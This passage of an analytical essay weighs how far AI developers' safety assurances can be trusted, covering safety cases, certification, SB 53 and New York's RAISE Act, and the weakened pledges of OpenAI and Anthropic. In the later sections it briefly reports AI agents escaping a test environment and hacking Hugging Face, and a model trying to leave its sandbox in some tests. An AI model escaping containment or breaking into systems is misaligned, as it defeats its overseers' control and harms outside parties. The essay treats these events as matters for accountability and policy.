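The surgery's top claim was that the system is acceptably safe for a stated purpose, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls an absolute safety claim. The paper's taxonomy, based mainly on a review of 112 studies, contrasts this with a marginal safety claim, that a system is at least as safe as a comparator such as its previous version. Developers tend to make marginal claims when they cannot measure safety directly, for instance because the AI is replacing human work that nobody certified.

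A marginal claim is much easier to test. The surgery could run the old and new models on the same 400 emails and count the mistakes. But if the old model missed a third of urgent emails, a new one that also missed a third would pass. A new model could also fail the comparison and still be acceptably safe, if the old one was far better than it needed to be.

Small losses can also build up across updates. Testers can rarely show that two versions are exactly equal, so they allow some tolerance. If each version may make up to 10% more mistakes than the last, the tenth update could make about 2.6 times (1.1¹⁰) as many mistakes as the original, even if every update passed its comparison. Mowshowitz had a similar worry about Anthropic's argument for Mythos 5.2.

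Lee and colleagues found that studies making comparative claims often named a baseline without stating whether it had been shown to be safe or how many failures were tolerable. At most about a tenth of the studies tied their claims to monitoring after release. A comparative claim is reasonable where people already accept the baseline, such as receptionists reading emails unaided. Otherwise it deserves no more acceptance than the absolute safety claim at the start of the chain of comparisons, and some chains have no such claim.

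### Testing whether the decision-maker understands

A sound safety case does little good if the person acting on it doesn't understand it. A well-written case used to be fair evidence that somebody had understood it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, two of whom reviewed DeepMind's case, argue that this is becoming less true, because teams work under pressure to release and can have AI produce a coherent document that nobody has thought through. They therefore want others to be able to examine the decision-maker's understanding.

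The decision-maker would write a Personal Understanding Statement, a short safety case about themselves whose top claim is that they understand enough to make this decision. They would have to show that they understand the system's safety case, the system in its setting, the decision itself, and why they are making it rather than an alternative. For each, they should be able to trace the reasoning, explain it in their own words, predict how it would change if the facts changed, challenge it and say how to revise it. The surgery's manager might have to work out what happens to the 1 in 100,000 figure if receptionists miss half of the model's mistakes, or find the flaw in a plausible argument written by an AI.

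The manager would also list what they do not understand and say whether the decision depends on it. They could rely on an expert for some parts, which Barrett and colleagues call warranted deference, but would have to explain why the expert deserved to be trusted.

A small team tried the method for 12 weeks on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use a Gemini coding agent. The analysis led the team to give up on approving the agent and consider instead whether the company should pay for more safeguards and evidence. Members also discovered gaps in their understanding of a case they had helped to write. But nobody took the tests that the team devised, so there is no evidence yet that people who pass them make better decisions. If the method works, outsiders could check whether the person who approved a model could explain why, which a safety case does not show.

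### The argument for independent certification

Most buyers will never read a safety case or question the person who signed it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues start from the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot tell good used cars from bad ones discount them all. An AI developer that spends heavily on safety likewise cannot charge more for it, because a careless rival can make the same claims. Publishing its model's weaknesses may leave it worse off than a company that says little, because competitors and people who might sue can use what it discloses.

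They propose independent certification that meets five conditions. Results must be comparable across systems. Certifiers must examine systems as people actually use them, including the safeguards and working practices around the model. They must measure benefits as well as harms. The body in charge must have no conflict of interest with the AI industry. Finally, buyers, investors and regulators must be able to act on the result without interpreting the technical evidence themselves.

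Papakonstantinou and colleagues scored ten schemes, including the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. The schemes generally did well on internal processes and risk management. None required evidence that a system benefits anyone, and most gave the people affected by AI little say. Only the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss scheme, scored strongly for giving the market a usable signal. The scores are the researchers' own judgements, based on public documents.

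One of the two objections they answer is that organisations lack the means to measure what certifiers would need to know. They reply that leading developers already have test results, monitoring logs and incident records, so certifiers could begin by standardising and verifying these, and ask for stronger evidence only at higher tiers. This answer is good for harms but weaker for benefits, because they acknowledge that no mature, widely adopted measures of benefit exist.

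The other objection is that the job belongs to the law, which has democratic authority and can compel companies. Supporters of certification reply that law moves slowly and sets only a minimum, while certification can give buyers a signal in the meantime and reward companies that do more. Compulsion also has drawbacks. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from an agency of the US Commerce Department, held that AI companies should have to prove their claims throughout a system's life. But it called compulsory certification of every AI system impractical, and noted the concern that licensing would protect established companies from newcomers.

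Papakonstantinou and colleagues acknowledge that buyers may not care about certificates, but point to SOC 2, a voluntary standard for auditing how companies protect customers' data. It became almost compulsory once large corporate buyers insisted on it.

A harder problem is that examining systems in use makes them difficult to compare. The surgery's safety case depends on its own patients and receptionists, so a bank could learn very little from it. A single grade covering both settings would have to leave out much of what made the surgery's case convincing.

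### Who checks the checkers

A certificate is itself an assurance, so people need grounds for accepting it. The assessor's independence is an obvious ground, but an assessor can lack it in several ways. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, say that evaluators must be free to reach and publish their own conclusions, able to run and repeat the tests, and able to continue their work over time.

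Adan and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise in which national AI safety institutes jointly tested AI agents. Kenya's institute built tasks involving fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. The Kenyan researchers received credit as co-authors, but that does not show they could have repeated the evaluation alone. Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that teams which designed their own tests but did not control the computing power, funding and model access never had more than partial independence. The sample is small and comes from published documents. But an assessor in a rich country is in a similar position if it depends on access that the developer can withdraw.

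Some proposals would put assessors inside the company, where they could see far more. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends settling assessors' access rights in advance, so that the developer cannot narrow them when a finding looks bad, and warns against giving the developer too much control over assessors' notes and records. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes letting assessors report "insufficient evidence" as a finding, so that a company cannot pass by withholding information.

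Independent assessors may still be incompetent. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025) considers making AI assurance a profession, with training, certification and codes of conduct, as in medicine and law. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that technology companies helped to found, makes more detailed recommendations in *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* (March 2026). Overseeing bodies would regularly test assessors against an agreed list of skills and keep a public register of members. They would also hear complaints, provide a protected channel for whistleblowers and publish the outcomes of disciplinary cases. Assessors would carry professional indemnity insurance once insurers offer suitable cover.

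Somebody then has to oversee the auditors. In their 2026 follow-up, Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American body that supervises the auditors of public companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. This body would need oversight too, but the chain of overseers can end if someone can compare the assessors' verdicts with what happened later. A buyer can learn from a register that an assessor is qualified and has no disciplinary record, but not how many of the systems the assessor passed later caused harm.

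Information about how assessed systems perform after release is scarce. Pratt's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* reports that assurers at a workshop said most of their work concerned systems before release. Unless someone also monitors the systems after release, a careless assessor can keep as clean a record as a careful one for years.

### Evidence that few people can read

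The main objection to the second view is that most people would still have to take somebody's word for the evidence. Six people with strong technical backgrounds spent a day a week for three months reviewing DeepMind's case, and that was only a first response. Much of the evidence about other models is confidential, some of it for good reasons. Brundage and colleagues accept that publishing more would not be enough, because experts would still have to interpret it. A member of the public who accepts an assurance on such evidence is trusting an expert, and so still needs recognised authority.

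Defenders of the view can reply that people benefit from open evidence without reading it. Hardly anyone who uses a mathematical theorem has checked the proof, but they know that many mathematicians could, and that some would be eager to find a mistake. One competent critic can expose an error, and can sometimes explain it in terms anyone can follow. People don't need to understand language models, for example, to see why the CrowdStrike failure was a problem for DeepMind's argument.

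The reply assumes that critics have examined the safety case. When nobody has criticised one, a layperson may be unable to tell whether critics found no fault or never looked. Even inside a company, the chief executive may defer to the head of technology, who defers to the head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open how an executive could show that such a chain of deference is justified. Members of the public rely on a longer chain and usually do not know who is in it.

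## The view that an assurance counts when its speaker must answer for it

People who hold the third view think an assurance is worth accepting because of what the developer would lose if it proved false. Outsiders may be able to find out what that loss would be even if they can't follow the evidence for the assurance. A developer that would lose a lot by making a false statement has a reason to check its internal records before speaking. Outsiders can then learn something about those records from its willingness to speak, without ever reading them.

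### Giving one's word

A walker comes to a frozen lake and sees a neighbour's footprints leading across it. The footprints are evidence that the ice will hold, but if the walker follows them and falls in, the neighbour has done nothing wrong. If the neighbour had told the walker, "You can cross, the ice will hold," the walker would have a complaint against the neighbour.

The philosopher Richard Moran built an account of testimony on this difference in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005). He argued that a speaker who tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth, and that this act gives the hearer a reason to believe it. The neighbour's footprints are just as good as evidence if left by accident, but words give this kind of reason only if the speaker freely offers them as a guarantee. Edward Hinchman, in *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005), described telling as an invitation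 to trust the speaker, which gives the hearer a reason to believe if the speaker deserves that trust and the hearer has no good grounds for doubt. Philosophers call this family of accounts the assurance view.

The rival view is that testimony is only evidence, like the footprints. Hearers learn from experience which people are usually right about which subjects, and infer that a given statement is probably true. The speaker's acceptance of responsibility matters only if it makes the statement more likely to be true. Jennifer Lackey supported this view in *Learning from Words* (2008) with the case of an eavesdropper. A second walker who overhears the neighbour seems to have as good a reason as the first to think that the ice will hold, despite having been promised nothing. Defenders of the assurance view can reply that only the first walker is entitled to complain. That is true, but it doesn't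 explain why a right to complain would give the first walker any more reason to think that the ice will hold.

Moran's account does explain what is wrong with a company that calls its model safe on the launch page and disclaims all responsibility in the terms of service. The company has invited trust and refused to answer for it. But someone deciding whether to accept a safety assurance mostly needs to know whether the model is safe, and for that they need an answer to Lackey's question. One answer from economics is that answerability affects who is willing to give an assurance.

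### How a penalty makes a statement informative

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses no more by making it when it is false than when it is true. If 70 of 100 developers have safe models but all 100 say their models are safe, a listener learns nothing from any one developer's assurance, because the chance that the developer's model is safe is still 70%.

Now suppose that the law penalises false assurances, and that this persuades 60% of the unsafe developers to keep quiet. All 70 safe developers still speak, but only 12 of the unsafe ones do. The chance that a developer who gives an assurance has a safe model is now

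0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.40),

or about 85%. The assurance may have exactly the same wording as before. Silence has become informative too, since every developer who says nothing has an unsafe model. Lackey's eavesdropper benefits as much as anyone, because the penalty deters false statements whoever happens to be listening. Product guarantees work in a similar way. The maker of a reliable fridge can offer a five-year guarantee cheaply, but the maker of a bad one would go broke on repairs.

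The penalty has to fall mainly on false statements. If the law were so unpredictable that it also silenced 60% of the safe developers, 28 safe and 12 unsafe ones would still speak, and the chance that a developer who speaks is safe would be back at 70%.

Liability also works only if unsafe developers know that they are unsafe or can find out. If 10 of the 30 sincerely believe that their models are safe, even a ruinous penalty for lying will not stop them from saying so, and the chance that a developer who gives an assurance is safe cannot rise above 70 in 80, or 87.5%. A law that punishes careless mistakes as well as lies can do better, because it gives these developers a reason to test their models properly. Somebody must also be able to discover afterwards that a statement was false. Liability therefore can't replace the outside checking that supporters of the second view want, though it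 can make a modest amount of checking more effective.

### California's rule against misleading statements

California applied this idea to catastrophic risk in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the whole Act. The Act applies to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

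The state's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they are following their own safety frameworks.

The Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. A false claim that a chatbot gives sound medical advice would normally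 fall outside the ban, no matter how many people relied on it.

The law also exempts any statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere but careless assurance is still a violation. But a developer that honestly and reasonably calls a risk low is not liable under this rule if the model then causes a disaster. In Moran's terms, the law makes the developer answer for its honesty and care, but not for the truth of what it said. A hearer who accepts Anthropic's "low" rating for Mythos 5.2 because of SB 53 should therefore take it to mean that Anthropic probably has defensible reasons for the rating.

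Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for a large developer that breaks the rule. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The section sets no penalty for smaller frontier developers, although the ban also applies to them. A customer who relied on a false assurance cannot sue under the Act. The Act leaves other legal duties and remedies intact, so the customer would have to use older law, such as consumer protection law, under which a court may dismiss vague praise as puffery.

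The same penalty applies if a large developer fails to comply with its own framework. This turns a formerly voluntary promise into a legal duty. The developer can still change the framework, but must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it.

### The size of the penalty

Suppose a developer believes there is a 25% chance that the state will catch it in a false statement and win the maximum penalty of $1 million. The expected cost is $250,000. If the developer cares only about money, the penalty will deter it only when it expects to gain less than that from the statement. Any company large enough to face the penalty takes in $250,000 in under four and a half hours. A false assurance that brought a major release forward by even one day would probably be worth more than the expected penalty.

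On these figures, the penalty alone seems unlikely to deter 60% of unsafe developers from giving assurances. If it deterred 2 of the 30, hearing an assurance would raise the chance of safety from 70% to about 71%.

The state could raise the expected cost by counting several violations, for example if a company repeated a false claim in several documents, but the Act does not explain how to count them. A public finding that a company lied about catastrophic risk could also drive away customers and lead investors to sue. These losses may well matter more than the fine, but they too depend on somebody discovering the lie.

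SB 53 provides few means of doing that. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and makes enforcement depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Whistleblowers are probably the most promising of these. The Act protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. A developer may black out trade secrets and security details in what it publishes, but must keep the full text for five years, so investigators could request it.

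In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the law's general design and say its purpose is to produce evidence for future policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies get the power to verify the companies' claims. But Ziosi and colleagues also say that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. Until it does, the state has little basis for a case against a company that lies carefully.

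### The first year of enforcement

SB 53 faced its first public test within weeks of taking effect. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's safety framework requires models with high cybersecurity risk to have special safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the high-risk level and that OpenAI did not appear to have applied the safeguards before release.

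OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". According to Fortune, the company had tried to clarify the point in the safety report it published with the model, saying that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to act on its own over long periods.

This was a dispute about uptake, because the two sides disagreed over what OpenAI had committed to. The statute's good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not a failure to comply with a framework. If OpenAI had told people that it was following its framework, an honest and reasonable misreading of the framework might excuse that statement. But OpenAI would apparently need its reading to be correct to defend against the charge that it had not followed the framework. A court could have settled whether a company gets the benefit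 of the doubt when the meaning of its own rules is disputed.

No court has done so. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law but did not confirm an investigation. No penalty, lawsuit or public decision to drop the matter appears to have followed by December 2026.

A far more serious event in July also fell outside the Act's reporting rules. OpenAI's agents, models that work through long tasks on their own, escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold. Most of the Act's categories of reportable incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. A California State Assembly analysis shows that legislators had narrowed some categories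 to incidents that actually caused harm. The same amendments added the good-faith exception and lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to models still in training or evaluation.

An incident can fall below the reporting threshold even if the company misled people about the controls that failed. In November, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleged that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, when it had missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping. The suit claims unfair competition and public nuisance, both under older law, according to IBTimes UK's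 *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state may have used broader law partly because statements about test environments might not count as statements about catastrophic risk under SB 53.

After eleven months, apparently no court has applied the false-statement clause in a reported case, so developers have to guess how judges will read "misleading" and "reasonable". The lack of cases might mean that companies have been honest, or that nobody has caught them. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish annual, anonymised reports on whistleblowers' disclosures, which should provide a little more information.

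### New York's RAISE Act

New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought it much closer to SB 53, and New York now uses the same $500 million revenue threshold for large developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million (previously $10 million), and each later one up to $3 million (previously $30 million).

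Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists a ban on false or misleading statements among the duties of every frontier developer. According to the law firm Davis Polk, large developers must also not mislead people about compliance with their frameworks, with the same exception as in California for reasonable statements made in good faith.

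The table shows the largest gain that each penalty would deter, using the same simple reasoning as before. The $10 million column shows the result for the maximum penalty that both states considered and then abandoned.

| Chance that the state catches the developer | $1 million (California; New York, first violation) | $3 million (New York, later violations) | $10 million (earlier versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
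| 5% | $50,000 | $150,000 | $500,000 |
| 25% | $250,000 | $750,000 | $2.5 million |
| 75% | $750,000 | $2.25 million | $7.5 million |

New York's higher penalty for repeat violations helps a little, but it applies only after the state has proved a first violation. Even the abandoned $10 million figure looks small beside the companies' revenue. A fixed sum also matters less as a company grows. The European Union avoids this problem by tying its maximum fines to worldwide turnover.

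Raising the chance of detection may be more practical than raising the fine, and Illinois's July 2026 law goes furthest in that direction by making audits compulsory. The law bans material misrepresentations about catastrophic risk or compliance with safety frameworks from January 2027, but doesn't require annual audits until 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The auditors will check whether developers follow their frameworks, and the Attorney General will receive the full reports.

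### Whether the rules reward silence

A cautious company lawyer might respond by telling staff to say nothing about catastrophic risk beyond what the law requires, because someone could later call an engineer's frank estimate in an interview misleading. Critics of SB 53 worry that the public will lose the frank statements it most needs to hear.

In the earlier example, suppose the penalty silences 30% of the safe developers as well as 60% of the unsafe ones. The chance that a developer who gives an assurance has a safe model then falls from 85% to 80%. The penalty does more damage to what people can learn from silence. Of the 39 developers who say nothing, 21 have safe models, so a hearer can no longer treat silence as a sure sign of danger, and an unsafe developer can keep quiet and pass for a cautious one.

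The good-faith exception should reassure the engineer somewhat, since an honest estimate with sensible reasons behind it is lawful even if it turns out wrong. But a company may prefer not to have to prove in court that its estimate qualified.

A better answer for defenders of these laws is that large developers are not free to stay silent. SB 53 requires them to publish a framework and, with each new frontier model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. Failing to publish a required document can bring as large a penalty as publishing a false one. A developer with bad results therefore has to disclose them or break the law.

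This answer works less well for smaller frontier developers, whose required reports cover details such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not catastrophic risk. The summaries on internal use are exempt from the state's public records law, so they inform only officials. No reporting duty can compel a company to be frank in interviews or to let its researchers speculate in public.

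Large developers can also comply while saying very little. A developer may report that "testing identified no significant concerns" without saying how many tests were run or what result would have counted as a concern. According to the National Law Review, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's governor signed in December 2025 barred knowing, material omissions from the required documents as well as false statements. Under the rule against misleading statements, a report that described nine reassuring tests and left out an alarming tenth could still be unlawful, but it would be much harder to show that a bland summary of all ten had misled anyone.

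Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) doubts that even full disclosure would be enough, noting that financial disclosure rules did not prevent the 2008 crash. It argues that disclosure changes conduct only when a law also has proper enforcement and performance standards. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have stopped developers from deploying models that failed certain safety tests, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53 has no such standard, so a developer can truthfully report that its model is dangerous, release it, and still comply with the law, as long as its own framework allows the release.

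## The view that developers' reassurances should be discounted

A law that holds a developer to its own safety framework is only as strict as the developer makes that framework. People who would discount developers' reassurances think most safety assurances have a similar weakness. They think a company's word should carry little weight in any form, because the company profits when people accept it.

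Discounting an assurance doesn't mean believing the opposite. If a used-car dealer says every engine is in good condition, the buyer can't infer from this that a particular engine is faulty.

On this view, developers' reassurances can be unreliable even when nobody is lying. People who think a company's product is too dangerous tend to avoid joining the company or to leave it. Those who stay have salaries, shares and years of work that depend on the risk being manageable, and they can come to believe sincerely, on weak evidence, that it is.

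Supporters of this view also point to the industry's record. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Anyone who had relied on one of the bans would have been let down, though a company can have good reasons to change a policy. The institute is also not a neutral judge, since it campaigns against the race to build superintelligence.

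### How reputation can make a promise credible

Developers can reply that they have a reputation to lose. Suppose a plumber promises a customer a new boiler part and could save £60 by secretly fitting a used one. The customer is worth £40 a year in profit and would otherwise stay for ten more years. If there is an even chance that the customer will notice and leave, cheating costs the plumber £200 on average, so it is better to keep the promise. In general, keeping a promise pays when

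*p* × *n* × *v* > *g*,

where *p* is the chance that the customer notices a breach, *n* is the number of years of business at stake, *v* is the profit lost in each of those years, and *g* is the immediate gain from cheating.

Reputation stops protecting the customer if any of the first three numbers is too small. A plumber who will retire in a year loses only £20 on average by cheating. If customers notice only one breach in ten, a plumber's average loss from cheating over ten years is £40. The only plumber in town may lose nothing, because even angry customers have no one else to hire.

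AI developers deal with many of their customers every month, which ought to encourage honesty, but their most important promises concern rare events, such as what they will do when a model first becomes too dangerous to release. A company that has kept a hundred small promises has never had so much to gain from breaking one. If it also believes that the first developer to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will have a decisive advantage, it may care little what customers think of it ten years later.

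Breaches are also hard to detect. Outsiders cannot watch a company divide up its computing power or decide that a model falls just below a threshold, so they often depend on leaks.

Finally, customers may not punish even a breach they see. Anthropic dropped its best-known safety promise on February 24, 2026. Mowshowitz, in *AI #163*, put Anthropic's annual recurring revenue at $19 billion at the end of that month and $30 billion in early April. Revenue might have grown faster if Anthropic had kept the promise, but any penalty from customers was small compared with the growth. Many customers had probably never heard of the promise, and those who had could not easily find a competitor with a better record. Employees may be a stronger check, because they see more of the company and can take their skills elsewhere.

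### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. AI researchers need compute, or computing power, for their experiments and compete for it inside a company. OpenAI called the new team its main bet but said many other teams would contribute.

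The team's two leaders left within days of each other in May 2024. Ilya Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. Jan Leike said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI said it had moved the team's researchers into its wider research arm (Holmes, *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*). Days after the departures, half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team had never received the computing power it was promised, and that OpenAI had refused its requests for chips. In 2026 the New Yorker put the team's share of computing power at about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew.

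OpenAI said in a 2024 letter that it had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across the company and that it was continuing to uphold it. The announcement partly supports this, since it mentioned other teams. But OpenAI had made the pledge for "superintelligence alignment", and in the letter it described the pledge as being for "AI safety", which could include much of the ordinary work of making a chatbot ready to sell.

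The size of the pledge is also unclear. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in the first year and doubled it every year, for a total of 1,500 unit-years over the four years. The table uses these invented figures to compare three readings of the pledge, assuming OpenAI used the pledged capacity at an even rate.

| What OpenAI promised | First year | Four years in total |
|---|---|---|
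| A fifth of all its capacity, including later purchases | 20 units (20%) | 300 unit-years (20%) |
| A fifth of the capacity it had in 2023, for four years | 20 units (20%) | 80 unit-years (5%) |
| One year's use of a fifth of its 2023 capacity, spread over four years | 5 units (5%) | 20 unit-years (1.3%) |

The most generous reading of OpenAI's promise would give the work fifteen times as much as the least generous. Even under the least generous reading, the work would have received 5% in its first year, which is more than the team allegedly got in the roughly ten months before its leaders left. OpenAI could still have kept its word if it gave the rest to other teams or planned to spend most of it later.

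The public cannot tell whether OpenAI did either. The company could settle much of the dispute by publishing how much computing power it gave to alignment research each year. Brundage and colleagues had asked companies to make this kind of checkable claim in 2020. Without those figures, OpenAI benefited from pledging a precise-sounding number, but nobody outside could hold the company to it.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

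The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards. In announcing it, Anthropic said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its ability to follow the safety procedures. The company was more direct with the British government, describing in *Responsible Capability Scaling* a "commitment to pause the scaling" of models or delay their release in those circumstances, under protocols it was "unilaterally adopting". *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version from May 2025, still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

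Nine months later, Anthropic replaced this commitment with two lists. One sets out what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors, and the other recommends stricter measures for the whole industry. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company said it "cannot commit to following" the stricter measures unilaterally. It also promised a public roadmap of safety goals, which it said were not hard commitments, and regular risk reports, some with outside review.

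Anthropic still makes some conditional promises to delay models. It says it will hold back a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It also says it will delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it has not yet matched them. Anthropic itself judges whether these conditions are met, and it warned that it would often not have enough information to tell.

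Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies did not settle the question, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Second, the American government had turned away from regulation and towards competitiveness. Third, no company could meet some of the later requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

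Anthropic said it could have defined the later safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge*.

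Competition was foreseeable, though, because Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, when it told the British government that it was acting unilaterally. A unilateral promise to stop is valuable mainly because others might not stop, so their failure to stop is a weak reason for withdrawing it. The difficulty of measuring biological risk is a better reason, since the company may not have known about it in advance, but it could also have been a reason for more caution.

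Whether Anthropic broke its promise depends partly on how readers understood it. Anthropic (2023) described the first version of the policy as a "public commitment" to a framework that would "evolve over time", so a careful reader knew that the company could change it. But reserving the right to make changes does not warn readers that a central commitment may be dropped. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level.

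Anthropic says it changed the policy before reaching the higher levels, so it does not admit to training a model that the old rules forbade. In that respect it resembles an insurer that cancels its flood policies when the river is rising. The insurer has not refused a valid claim, but its customers have lost the protection they wanted.

The reasons for the timing are also disputed. That week, the Pentagon was threatening to cancel a $200 million contract unless Anthropic relaxed restrictions on the use of its models. Duffy and Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, found no clear link between the threat and the policy change. According to their source, Anthropic was still refusing to relax its limits on AI-controlled weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The company was therefore risking the contract and a government blacklisting to keep those limits in the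 same week it gave up another.

Even if Anthropic's reasoning was sound, acting on it could leave everyone worse off. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and faster development pushes companies to loosen their commitments further. Anthropic also lists three more versions of its policy between April and the end of May 2026, so someone who relied on the February version would soon have needed to check it again.

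### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. They say the company uses "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public, although it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that it is "not a safe AI company".

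The statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include campaigners for a pause in AI development and Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of speeding it up. People who disagree so deeply about AI are unlikely to share the same bias, which makes their agreement more persuasive. But some have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded one of Anthropic's competitors and now runs another AI company.

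There is good evidence that Anthropic is pursuing what it warns about. Its securities filing described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*. The physicist Max Tegmark, who signed the statement, told The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) that the company was presenting this process as a threat to the public and as an advantage to investors. The two descriptions are compatible, since a powerful technology can be both. But an investor who read only one and a member of the public who read only the other would form very different ideas of the company.

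The word "quietly" is harder to defend, at least for the February change, because Anthropic announced the change, explained it and published the new text. The charge about regulation probably depends on how one judges the draft bill that leaked in October. According to Mowshowitz, Anthony Cimino of Anthropic said the bill did not include everything the company wanted to become law. Mowshowitz thought that offering such a weak starting point was itself a very bad sign.

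Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) pointed out that the statement is an accusation about conduct and does not report a technical test of any model. The signatories also do not say what a safe AI company would have to do, a fault shared by the marketing lines they attack. The statement is a reason to discount Anthropic's promises about its future conduct, but it has little bearing on whether Claude Mythos 5.2 tried to leave its sandbox in 3.1% of test scenarios.

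The share sale went ahead and raised more than $81 billion, the most ever. Investors may have disbelieved the accusation, or believed it and expected to make money anyway.

### People who left

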